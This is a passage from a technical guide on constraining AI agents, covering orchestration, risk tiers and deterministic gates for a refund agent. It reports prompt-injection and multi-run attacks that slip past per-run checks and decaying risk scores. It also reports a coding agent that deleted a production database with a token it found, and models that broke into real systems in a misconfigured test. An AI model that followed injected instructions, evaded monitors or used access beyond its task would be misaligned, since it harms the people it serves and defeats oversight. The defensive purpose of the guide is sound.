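Lwin and Kumar (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had three models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. They kept the models, prompts and tools the same and varied only how the steps were controlled. In one arrangement, code fixed the order of editing, validation and testing. In the other, the model chose the order, how to repair failures and when to stop.

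For this task, fixed control mainly saved money, using up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. It was also slightly more accurate in bad runs. At the fifth percentile, translated programs gave the right output for 95.1% to 96.2% of test inputs under fixed control, against 94.1% to 95.8% under model control. But model control more often produced a program that ran and passed every test, probably because the model could choose a new repair when the first one failed. Its success rates for the three models were 91.8%, 93.7% and 90.6%, against 90.2%, 91.0% and 87.2% under fixed control. Lwin and Kumar emphasise fixed control's gain in worst-case accuracy, but that gain was at most one percentage point, while model control's success rates were up to 3.4 points higher.

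Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, measured whether constraints make repeated runs more alike. Two small open models each calculated expected losses on twelve loans and classified ten contract clauses, 100 times per arrangement. The first set of constraints fixed the order of four steps, allowed one tool at each step, validated the outputs and limited retries. A second version also checked the model's plan against a fixed format before any tool ran. The table gives the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one:

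| Task and model | Free agent | First constraints | Plan check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first constraints significantly improved one case, made two worse and had no clear effect on the fourth. Dhage traced this to the wording of the plans. A run with "load_document" in its plan counted as different from one with "Load Document", even if both then did the same thing. Successful runs already used tools in almost the same order and produced almost identical outputs.

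The final column is weaker evidence than it looks for Mandl and colleagues' claim that checking plans removes variation. The plan check stores a standard list of steps in place of the model's own words, so the record leaves out differences in wording by design. Tasks succeeded in at least 97% of runs under every arrangement, which left little room for improvement. Compared with the free agent, Qwen finished 14% to 25% faster with the plan check, while Gemma took 41% to 47% longer. Both tasks followed the same four steps every time, so by the first question above, the order should have been in ordinary code anyway.

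Constraints can help more when they return useful errors to the model. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes a "dual-state architecture" that keeps two records. One lists which checks the work has passed, and only code can update it. The other holds everything the model has written, including failed attempts. If the work fails a check, the task stays at the same step and the model tries again with the error message in its context.

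Thompson tested 13 small models on three programming tasks, 50 times each, and compared a single attempt with a version that allowed retries. Retries raised the success rate by as much as 66 percentage points. Some of the gain would come from extra attempts alone, since a model that passes half the time would pass at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time. But the largest gain was for a model that never wrote a working password checker in a single attempt and did so 66% of the time with retries, so the error messages from failed attempts probably helped too. The weakest model failed every task, with or without retries.

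In another experiment, a model first wrote the tests and then tried to write a program that passed them. On the password task, success fell to 14% for the largest of three models and to zero for the other two. Those two had reached 100% on the earlier password task, which used tests that no model had written. The new tests often contained mistakes, such as requiring error messages in the wrong order, and so rejected correct programs. Thompson recommends that a person review such tests before the workflow uses them. The result also supports the rule that the model should not control an exit check's conditions.

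### Checking a whole plan

If the refund agent reads order 1001 and then refunds order 1002, each call has valid arguments, but the plan is wrong. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes "schema-gated orchestration" to catch such errors. The user and the model can discuss a task freely, but nothing runs until code has validated the complete plan, including how the output of each step feeds the next. In the paper's scientific example, this catches a step that would use columns missing from the data an earlier step loads.

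Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 industrial research experts, whose organisations wanted both repeatable computation and the freedom to change an analysis by describing it. They had language models score 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on determinism and on flexibility. No system scored 5 on both, and the two that came closest, OpenAI's tool calling and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, scored around 4 on each. The definitions partly explain this, because a 5 for flexibility requires "minimal structural constraint". The scores describe the systems' design, not how well they perform.

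The proposal's main drawback is that the system can run only tools and workflows that someone has registered. For any other request, it must refuse or direct the user to write a new one. Strickland and colleagues have not yet tested the architecture in deployment, so nobody knows how often users would need a tool or workflow that isn't registered.

### Salesforce's Agent Graph

Salesforce, a business software company, sells a hybrid of fixed and model-chosen steps as part of Agentforce, its agent platform. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, on the company's engineering blog, describes how a tester gave an early refund agent the phrase "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay the refund.

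Agent Graph now represents such a process as tasks connected by permitted transitions. The refund process must start with an identity task, and it moves on only when a verification function returns success. Within a task, the model can still interpret what the customer writes and choose how to word its replies. Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. There should be none in deciding whether the shop has verified a customer's identity, but the model can have plenty of freedom in wording a friendly request for the order number.

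Developers write the process in a language called Agent Script, which Salesforce's software converts into the graph. At each point in the graph, a program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine runs the fixed rules as code and calls a model only where the developers have written instructions for one. Developers can also hide an action from the model until a condition holds. For example, a bank transfer action appears only after code has checked the accounts, amount and limit. Salesforce made the new version generally available in February 2026. In the previous version, the model made every decision, and even a simple conversation needed at least three model calls.

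The company's guide for architects also describes mistakes that the new design makes possible. If developers let the model set the variable that reveals the transfer action, the model can again decide when the checks are complete. If the variable stays on after the transfer, the model may repeat it. Some rules run again after every tool call, so a payment placed among them could go out twice. One display setting ends the step early, which skips any rules meant to run after the model. Developers can find these faults with ordinary tests, but only if they know when each rule runs.

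A model may also choose which part of the graph handles a message, and if it chooses wrongly, the wrong fixed steps run. The two accounts show that a large company found a freely acting agent unsuitable for some processes, and they describe how the company replaced it. Neither gives error rates before and after the change, so they don't show how much more reliable the replacement is.

### When no branch fits

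The main advantage of a fixed graph is that testers can list its paths and try each one. They can also prove that every path to a refund passes through the identity check. This gets harder as the graph grows. Ten yes-or-no choices in a row can produce as many as 1,024 paths, and a graph that large is difficult to review or change.

The customer with the cracked lamp wants a partial refund and has a new address, so a graph that assigns each message to a single branch will handle only one of the two requests. Three kinds of request can occur in seven combinations. A programmer can avoid drawing all seven by having the code run the branches one after another, but then has to choose the order, because the shop should pay a refund before it closes the account.

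Other requests fit no branch. A customer might ask the shop to refund her sister, who paid for the lamp. Mui warns that rigid decision trees fail on such messages, which are also where an agent that chooses its own steps is most useful. Mandl and colleagues recommend letting a model stop and ask for review when a requirement is unclear, which is better than forcing it to pick the nearest branch.

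The shop can therefore send anything under "something else" to a free agent that has only `read_order` and `draft_reply`, and have an employee review its drafts. If many customers ask about refunds to relatives, programmers can add a branch for those requests. If half of all messages still end up under "something else" after several additions, the graph probably doesn't suit the task, and the shop may do better with a free agent whose tools enforce the important limits.

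## Sorting actions into low, medium and high risk

An agent that chooses its own actions can make both minor and serious mistakes. If the refund agent words a draft badly, an employee can fix it before the customer sees it. But if it refunds $5,000 for a sofa that arrived in perfect condition, the shop may never get the money back. Developers therefore sort the agent's possible actions into risk tiers, which help them decide where fixed rules, reviews and tests matter most.

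### From tools to kinds of call

The sorting takes three steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, including those it should rarely need, such as `delete_account`.
2. For each tool, list the arguments and recorded facts that change what a call does. The effect of a refund depends on the amount, that of a reply on who receives it, and that of a new address on whether a parcel is waiting to go out.
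3. Rate each resulting kind of call by its reversibility, its reach, the sensitivity of the data, the money involved and how soon somebody would notice an error.

The second step is necessary because a $20 refund and a $5,000 refund use the same function. If the shop gave `issue_refund` a single rating, it would have to treat the $5,000 refund as routine or review every $20 one. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) also rates calls rather than tools, because one function can read a single record or export thousands, depending on its arguments.

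For the refund shop, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The shop can restore the earlier state exactly | The shop can repair or absorb the error at some cost | Nobody can undo the harm |
| Reach | Nobody outside the shop | One customer | Many customers, or a stranger |
| Data sensitivity | Nothing the customer doesn't already know | The shop's internal notes | Another person's details, or payment data |
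| Money | None | Up to $50 | More than $50 |
| Time to notice | Before the action takes effect | Later, but before losses grow | Only after large or lasting harm |

Reach and sensitivity need separate rows because, as *AURA-Eval* (2026) points out, a leaked password is equally sensitive whether it reaches one person or a thousand, but the scale of the leak differs. The last row is easy to forget. A customer who receives too little will probably complain the same day, but one who receives too much may say nothing, and the shop may not find the error until it does its monthly accounts.

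A call's tier is its highest rating in any row. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, use the same rule to stop averages from hiding a serious risk. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages only 1.17 but still counts as high risk. The drawback is that few useful agents are rated low risk. Even remembering earlier messages within a session is enough to make an agent medium risk. ARC also rates whole agents, so the refund agent would be high risk because it can pay out money, even when it is only writing a draft. This could help a company choose which agents to examine first, but the shop still has to rate the individual calls.

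### Where published schemes disagree

OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Its examples of high-risk actions include "authorizing large refunds", so in practice the risk depends on the amount as well as the tool.

Younesi uses four tiers. R0 covers calls that only read. R1 covers reversible changes with little impact, such as saving an unsent draft. R2 covers changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy, and R3 covers destructive actions and those that are difficult to reverse. The tiers were an input to a system in which a small model hands difficult steps to a larger one, but they made no clear difference. With the same share of steps handed over, the system completed 82.7% of tasks with or without the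 risk information. Wrong calls in tier R2 or above fell from 5.8% to 3.8% with the risk information, a difference of one step out of 52, and the test contained no R3 calls. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations rather than a safety standard.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action for banks, ordered mainly by reversibility. The first four are reading, analysing, drafting and recommending. The next four are writing to internal records, committing internal changes, contacting outsiders and making limited transactions such as blocking a card. The last four are moving funds, filing with regulators, changing permissions or infrastructure, and creating other agents. The final two rank highest because they can increase what the agent can do.

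Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used keywords to sort 968 tools from a collection of agent runs into low risk (920), medium risk (27) and high risk (21). They used these labels to train classifiers that predict, from a model's internal activity, how risky its next call will be. The classifiers matched the labels for 88% to 96% of calls from the same collection, but for only 44% to 53% of calls from another benchmark, which had different tools and prompts. In one test on the original collection, the classifier was right 90% of the time, barely better than the 89% it would have scored by always answering "low".

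The table applies the four schemes to the shop's calls, using each scheme's descriptions or its closest example:

| Call | OpenAI | Younesi | Hsu and colleagues | Tatsat and Shater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's order | Low | R0 | No grade | Low |
| Send her a reply | No example | R2 | Hard to reverse | High |
| Refund $20 | Below high | R2 | Irreversible | No example |
| Refund $5,000 | High | R2 or R3 | Irreversible | No example |
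| Delete her account | High | R3 | No clear class | High |

The schemes differ most on replies and small refunds. A polite email to a customer is in the top tier if that tier covers all outside communication, but in the second-highest if the top tier covers only destructive actions. A $20 refund counts as irreversible because it moves money, though the shop could easily absorb the loss. OpenAI rates cancelling an order high risk, while Tatsat and Shater rate it medium in a share-trading exercise. Based on keywords, they also rate a tool called "run-code" medium and one called "python_exec" high, though both names suggest running a program.

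Risk rankings also differ on deletion. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reserves its top tier for actions involving money and credentials, and puts deletions in the middle tier with sent messages. In the paper's tests, 16 models followed instructions from someone without authority in 45.9% of runs when the action was reversible and in 44.8% when it moved money or credentials. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be more careful with riskier actions.

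These schemes all rest on judgement and serve different purposes. The shop doesn't have to adopt any of them, but it should record its reason for each call's rating so that a colleague can challenge the reason as well as the rating.

### Fixed tiers and run-time scores

With a fixed tier, developers set the rule for rating each kind of call in advance. The rule can take into account the amount or recorded facts, but it stays the same. With a run-time score, the program calculates the risk of each proposed call from what has happened so far. *STARS* (2026) combines the two by starting from a fixed rating of what a tool can do, then adding signals from the request, the arguments, the run's history and the trustworthiness of earlier tool results.

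The *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) does the calculation with ordinary arithmetic:

```
score = min(100, action + resource + context + history + anomaly)

0 to 39:    approve
40 to 69:   send to a person
70 to 100:  deny
```

Suppose a small refund scores 30 points, so the program approves it. If the program recently denied another request from this agent, the history term adds 20 points, and the refund goes to a person instead. After three denials within ten minutes, the program temporarily blocks further requests, whatever their score. The same inputs always give the same score, so an auditor can reconstruct every decision.

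Scores can account for circumstances that a fixed lookup leaves out. For example, a $40 refund is more suspicious if the agent has just read a message containing a fake note from the manager. But if the score is a sum, a call with one serious problem can pass as long as everything else looks fine. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) takes an example from a software vendor's documentation, where a filter quarantines a message if a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else is wrong with it, so it gets through.

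Zabolotnii compared such a score with a rule that requires every check to pass, using 174 invented cases of a coding agent trying to change a file. With the example weights, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. After tuning with hindsight, it agreed with the stricter rule in every case. Zabolotnii proves that the two rules always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The proof assumes yes-or-no warnings with positive weights, each of which sometimes occurs alone. If three warnings are worth 30, 40 and 80 points and the threshold is 70, neither of the first two blocks the call on its own. If the threshold is 30, any warning blocks the call, so adding up the points is unnecessary.

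The stricter rule still misses problems that no check looks for, because it only changes how the program combines the checks' results. On 124 further cases, which a model from another company wrote without seeing the checks, both rules let through 35 of 79 bad changes.

Three papers support keeping absolute prohibitions separate from risk scores. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on sending personal data to an outside address without explicit approval. A low score should never override the ban, but a score can be used to decide whether an otherwise permitted call needs extra approval or logging. The system in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026) similarly denies a command to delete a whole database, regardless of context. In *AIRGuard* (2026), a run-time risk label can make the checks stricter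 but can't permit an action that nobody authorised.

The shop can therefore combine prohibitions, fixed tiers and scores in this order:

```
if breaks_prohibition(call): forbidden
tier = fixed_tier(call, records)
tier = max(tier, runtime_tier(call, history))
```

The last line can raise a tier but never lower it. Even if someone manipulates the scoring so that a $5,000 refund rates as harmless, the refund stays in the high tier. The next section covers how to enforce the tiers.

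### Sensitive reads and misleading names

Tatsat and Shater rate access to financial data as low risk because reading changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues do not grade reads for reversibility and leave data theft out of scope, but they add a separate label for the sensitivity of what an agent can access. They warn that this label can considerably raise the risk of a read-only agent, which a developer who copies only the reversibility grades would miss.

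Reading is risky because the model can repeat what it has read in a later reply. The shop should therefore rate a read by the harm the data could do if it leaked. Reading can also expose the agent to hostile instructions, such as the fake manager's note. Surapani and colleagues describe an email inbox as both a source of data and a place where attackers can leave instructions.

Names and descriptions can also mislead. Surapani and colleagues describe tools whose descriptions are malicious, leave out important effects or no longer match the code. In the shop, `change_address` might also redirect parcels that staff have already packed, and `draft_reply` might post its text automatically if nobody edits it within an hour. A keyword search would find only "change" and "draft". To rate the tools properly, somebody has to read their code or run them in a test copy of the shop and compare the records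 before and after. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also checks what a tool does, comparing its actual behaviour with its declared behaviour while the agent runs.

### Low-risk calls that add up

Calls that would each pass on their own can cause harm together, as when an agent reads one person's order and describes it to someone else. *ToolGuardian* can block network communication after an agent has read sensitive data, even if the agent has permission for both. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a simpler approach, which removes one permission from each dangerous pair before a task starts. This sometimes removes a permission the task needs. The paper proposes watching for the use of both permissions during the run instead, but doesn't test this.

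Listing dangerous pairs won't catch longer chains. *SciTrace* (2026), which covers agents for scientific research, checks the whole sequence of tool calls. It caught 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that checks on single steps had missed. A harmful action can also be split among several agents. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, a second that prepares a payment and a third that submits it, so no single agent carries out the whole action. They recommend recording and testing the combined action.

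Risk also adds up when an agent repeats an action. Twenty refunds of $50 cost as much as one of $1,000. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden instruction that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. The paper's system limits running totals as well as single calls. If the user states a limit, such as three emails, the system blocks anything beyond it. It also estimates how many calls and how much text a normal task needs, using the 95th percentile of past runs. If the agent exceeds that estimate, the system pauses the call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

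On the hardest of four benchmarks, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, the share was at most 1.4%. The estimated limits are deliberately loose. After each pause, the system raises the limit by half, so a limit of 10 calls becomes 15 and then 22.5. This may be reasonable for unusually long tasks, but a refund budget should be firm.

### When the checks start afresh

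Totals don't help if they reset with each new run. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through a queue of tasks without supervision. The agent's memory carries over between runs, but ordinary safety checks start again each time. If a check misses 5% of attacks, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of fourteen attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

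The test sequences drew on 200 harmless tasks with simulated tools. Each sequence contained ten tasks and had a clean version and five attacked versions, which gave 1,000 attacked sequences for each defence. The attacks used no suspicious wording. In one, the attacker resubmitted a rejected request with an approval older than the rejection. In another, the attacker waited for an earlier warning to fade. In four of the five kinds of attack, only records from several runs could reveal the violation. In the fifth, a false claim about the outcome contradicted the log of tool calls, which the ordinary checks did not keep.

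The researchers' own system, LoopHarness, keeps its safety records between runs. It tracks rejected requests, the source of each memory, accumulated warnings and the number of risky irreversible actions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean target tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Checks within each run | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same checks plus a fading risk score | 97.6% | 97.3% |
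| A judge that sees only the final response | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| An audit after the whole sequence | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| LoopHarness | 0.1% | 96.9% |

When the researchers removed one part of LoopHarness at a time, the success rate of the attack aimed at that part rose by 96 to 97.5 percentage points.

A separate experiment shows that an attacker can get past a fading risk score by waiting. A warning set the risk to 0.8, each later run multiplied it by 0.7, and the system blocked a sensitive task while the risk was at least 0.5. No attacks succeeded after one quiet run, when the risk was 0.56, but 97.0% succeeded after two, when it was 0.392. LoopHarness instead locks the score after certain clear violations, and no attacks then succeeded after any of the delays tested. But it has no safe way to remove the lock, and in one test with the lock on, its completion rate for the full set of tasks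 was zero.

Wu and colleagues designed the attacks so that the evidence was in records the ordinary checks didn't have, and built LoopHarness to examine those records. The gap between 97.6% and 0.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often real agents fail. It mainly confirms that a check can't act on information it never receives. In a different test, where the attacks left evidence within single runs, ordinary checks let through 2.9% of attacks over five runs and 6.2% over ten, while LoopHarness let through none. The figure for ordinary checks was still 6.2% over twenty runs, so the misses didn't accumulate as the independence formula predicts. The researchers used only one random seed and one assignment of models to roles.

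One of their proofs is useful to the shop. If a system stops after *B* risky irreversible actions, and at most *m* such actions can happen between two checks of the count, the total can never exceed *B* + *m* − 1, however long the agent runs and whatever the model does. With a limit of three and up to two actions between checks, the total cannot exceed four. The bound covers only actions that fixed rules can recognise as risky. The shop should therefore keep refund totals and rejected requests in its database, where they survive from one customer message to the next.

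### Changing a call to lower its tier

A call's risk tier depends partly on how programmers built the tool, so they can often lower it, for example by letting the agent save drafts but not send them. Surapani and colleagues recommend that email tools distinguish drafting from sending, and internal recipients from external ones. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea more widely by letting high-risk calls become drafts or requests for confirmation instead of running immediately.

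Delay works in a similar way. `delete_account` could close the account immediately and erase the data thirty days later, so that a customer who wrote in anger can change her mind. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay. For `change_address`, the shop could hold the new address as pending until the customer confirms it through the email address already on file. This would also stop a thief from diverting the customer's next parcel with a single persuasive message.

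Spending caps limit the size of a loss, though they don't make it reversible. The shop might allow $50 per refund, $100 per customer each month and $1,000 a day in total. The per-refund cap alone would let the agent split a large refund into many small ones. The daily cap limits the total, however many calls the agent makes.

If an action has no exact reverse, programmers can sometimes prepare a compensating step. A mistaken email can't be unsent, but sending a correction may repair most of the damage. Database engineers use a pattern called a saga for long processes, in which each step has a compensating step. If the process fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

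Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turned reversibility into a number. Someone who knows the tools puts each action in one of five grades: it has an exact reverse, it is reversible under certain conditions, compensation is possible at a loss, it uses something up permanently, or it has an outside effect that nobody can recall. The last two score 0. The others receive a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for confidence in the grade, and compensation reduces it according to the loss:

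```
exact reverse:         w
conditional reverse:   w if the condition holds, otherwise 0
compensation:          w × (1 − loss)
whole sequence:        the lowest score of any step
```

If the shop is 95% confident that it can compensate for a refund at a loss of 30%, the refund scores 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665. The main version of POLAR blocks anything below 0.8, so it would stop this refund and any plan that includes it.

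Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks. On airline tasks, task completion scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points for four of the models. On retail tasks, scores fell for five of the six, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. Overall, scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The scores don't directly measure prevented harm, so POLAR may have stopped some serious mistakes even in the retail tests. But blocking every irreversible action also blocks refunds and cancellations that customers are entitled to request. Reversibility seems more useful for deciding how carefully to check a call than whether to allow it.

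### What nobody can undo

*AURA-Eval* distinguishes between restoring data and undoing an action's consequences. If the agent emails one customer's address to her former partner, the shop can delete its copy of the message but can't make him forget what he read. Replacing a password locks an intruder out but doesn't reverse what he did with the old one. Time can also make an error permanent. The shop may be able to stop a refund within an hour, but not after the customer has withdrawn the money and closed her bank account.

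*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and recovery can never be enough for harm that is irreversible and greater than an organisation is willing to accept. Either the agent must lack permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate process with its own authorisation. The simplest way to prevent disclosure is to keep the data away from the model. `read_order` could leave out the customer's own payment details as well as reject requests for other customers' orders.

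### The refund agent's risk table

The ratings below assume that the agent still has all six tools and that the shop has set the caps described above. They depend only on facts that code can look up, such as who owns an order or which address will receive a reply.

| Kind of call | Tier | Deciding reason | Possible redesign | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order`, the customer's own order | Low | It changes nothing, and she already knows the contents | None needed | Low |
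| `read_order`, someone else's order | High | The model could reveal a stranger's details | Return only the customer's own orders | Call impossible |
| `draft_reply` | Low | Nobody outside the shop sees it | None needed | Low |
| `send_reply`, to the customer, after reading only her orders | Medium | The shop can correct a mistake but can't unsend it | Save a draft for an employee to send | Low |
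| `send_reply`, to anyone else or after reading someone else's order | High | Nobody can undo a disclosure | Fix the recipient in code and restrict `read_order` | Call impossible |
| `change_address`, no parcel waiting | Medium | The customer may not notice until her next order | Wait for confirmation through the email on file | Low |
| `change_address`, parcel waiting | High | The parcel could go to a thief | Wait for confirmation and apply the change only to later orders | Low |
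| `issue_refund`, up to $50 and within the monthly total | Medium | The shop can absorb the loss | None needed | Medium |
| `issue_refund`, above $50 or the monthly total | High | The loss could be large and hard to recover | Prepare the refund for an employee to release | Low |
| `delete_account` | High | The customer loses her records permanently | Close the account now and erase it after thirty days | Medium |

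## Placing fixed rules between the agent and its tools

The shop's risk table depends on its caps and restrictions holding whatever the model chooses. They wouldn't hold reliably if the shop only wrote them into the agent's instructions, as a small software company learned in April 2026.

### A rule that nothing enforced

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, described how a coding agent deleted the company's data. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an access token, which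 works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deleting volumes. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. As quoted, the rule covers commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it arguably didn't apply to a deletion at Railway. The explanation is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced it afterwards, when asked. The main problem, which better wording would not have fixed, was that nothing outside the model checked the request against any rule. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions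 a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing".

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that Railway's system carried out the request because it had a valid token. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, however, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Railway later recovered the data. It had long given customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, and after the incident it extended this to deletions requested by programs.

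An instruction is text that the model takes into account when it chooses an action. A deterministic boundary is code or isolation outside the model that determines, the same way every time, which actions can take effect. Instructions help, but they don't prevent every unsafe action. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models by having them continue tasks from just before the point where an earlier agent had done something risky. The models acted safely in 4.9% to 25.6% of cases without safety instructions and in 16.5% to 69.2% with them, so even the best result left almost a third of cases unsafe. These models are old, and the researchers picked situations where agents had already done something risky, so little can be inferred from these rates about ordinary work today.

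Rewriting an ignored instruction may not help either. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes repeated edits to a project's instruction file to stress that agents needed a permit. Each edit felt like progress, but none changed what the next agent did.

### Removing, restricting and isolating

The shop can build its boundary in four steps. It first removes the tools the agent doesn't need, then restricts the agent's credentials, then isolates its environment, and finally puts a gate in front of each remaining call that could do harm. This order saves work because the shop doesn't have to write rules for actions that are already impossible.

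The shop should first remove `delete_account` from the refund agent's tools, since customers can close their accounts on a web page. It can hide dangerous but necessary tools until a condition holds, as in Salesforce's Agent Graph. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises an email. The agent does not need a tool that sends or deletes messages, and if it has one, a hostile instruction in the email might cause the agent to use it. The paper's method withholds each risky tool until the task requires it and an authorisation condition, such as a confirmed recipient, is met.

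In their tests, which included seven commercially hosted models, this stopped hidden instructions from triggering the withheld tools. It failed when the hidden text could set the authorisation condition. For example, if a customer's message can mark her identity as verified, the tool becomes available to anyone who writes the right sentence. Only trusted code or an explicit action by the user should be able to set such a condition. The program must also reject calls to a withheld tool, because a model might guess its name. Once the tool is available, the method does not prevent wrong arguments, such as the wrong refund amount.

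Removing tools would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent could run any command and had a token whose broad permissions included deleting volumes. The refund agent should therefore not hold the key to the shop's payment provider. Instead, the refund function can run as a separate service that has its own account, holds the key and accepts requests from the agent. Even if the agent contacts the payment provider another way, it then has no credential to present. Developers should also search the agent's files for forgotten tokens, since the one at PocketOS was in a file unrelated to the task.

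Isolation limits which files, networks and other systems the agent can reach. The refund agent needs the order database and the shop's refund and email services, but not the open internet. This limit has to be enforced in the network settings, not only stated in the instructions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model broke into real organisations' systems. Each time, the model's task was to find hidden information on a simulated network. Claude was told in its prompts that there was no internet access, but the outside company that ran the tests had misconfigured the environment, Fortune (2026) reported. Claude searched for its target and treated real systems as part of the exercise.

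In that case the people running the test wrongly believed the environment was isolated. A check before the run, such as trying to open an outside website from inside the environment, can reveal this kind of error. Backups should also be isolated from the agent. Crane's most recent usable copy outside the deleted volume was three months old, so the shop should keep its backups where the agent's credentials don't work.

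### A gate for refunds

After these steps, the agent can still call `issue_refund` because its job requires it. That function already rejects refunds above the order's price or after day 60. The gate below adds the shop's caps per refund, per customer per month, and per day.

```
function refund_gate(call, customer, records):
    order = records.order(call.order_id)
    if order is missing or order.customer != customer:
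        return reject("This is not the customer's order.")
    if call.amount <= 0:
        return reject("The amount must be positive.")
    if call.amount > 50:
        return reject("An employee must release this refund.")
    if records.month_total(customer) + call.amount > 100:
        return reject("An employee must release this refund.")
    if records.day_total + call.amount > 1000:
        return reject("The shop has reached its daily limit.")
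    return allow

function handle_refund(call, customer):
    lock(refund_totals)
    decision = refund_gate(call, customer, current_records())
    if decision == allow:
        add_to_totals(customer, call.amount)
        decision = issue_refund(call.order_id, call.amount)
        if decision is a rejection:
            subtract_from_totals(customer, call.amount)
    unlock(refund_totals)
    return decision
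```

The gate only reads records, and `handle_refund` changes them. `customer` comes from the login, so the model can't set it. The program adds the amount to the totals before it pays, so a crash between those two lines leaves the totals too high, which is safer than too low.

Suppose the shop has refunded $930 today when the model decides to refund half the price of the $80 lamp. The order belongs to the customer, and $40 is positive and below $50. It is her first refund this month, so her monthly total would be $40. The day's total would be $970, and the gate allows the call. `issue_refund` then confirms that the shop delivered the lamp 34 days ago and that $40 doesn't exceed its price before paying the refund.

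A few minutes later another customer reports a broken vase, and the model requests a refund of $35. The call passes every check until the last, where 970 + 35 gives $1,005, which is over the shop's budget. The gate rejects the call and sends the model the reason instead of a payment confirmation. The vase may well have arrived broken, but the gate doesn't judge whether the claim is valid. An employee can still release the refund.

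### Which rules a gate can enforce

A daily cap suits a gate because every violation happens at a definite moment. Once the shop has refunded $1,005, no later action can bring it back within the limit for that day. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, in a technical sense that has nothing to do with how dangerous a violation is. If *P* is the set of runs that obey the rule, then:

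```
for every run x outside P, there is a step n such that
no continuation of x_1, x_2, ..., x_n is in P
```

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program run and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this result to gates on agents' tool calls, which can include irreversible payments and take arguments of any value. Ray requires that a gate never let a violation through and never block or alter a call in a run that obeys the rule. A deterministic gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property that some run can satisfy and the gate has enough memory to determine whether the run so far is acceptable.

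One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. To enforce it, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent can't change. Another rule prohibits the agent from sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The gate only has to record the withdrawal to enforce this rule.

A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed." When the agent requests a payment, the confirmation might arrive at the next step or a thousand steps later. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the run breaks the rule and the money has already been sent. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have obeyed the rule. A gate has to allow or block the payment immediately, while a more powerful kind of monitor can hold it back and release it when the confirmation comes.

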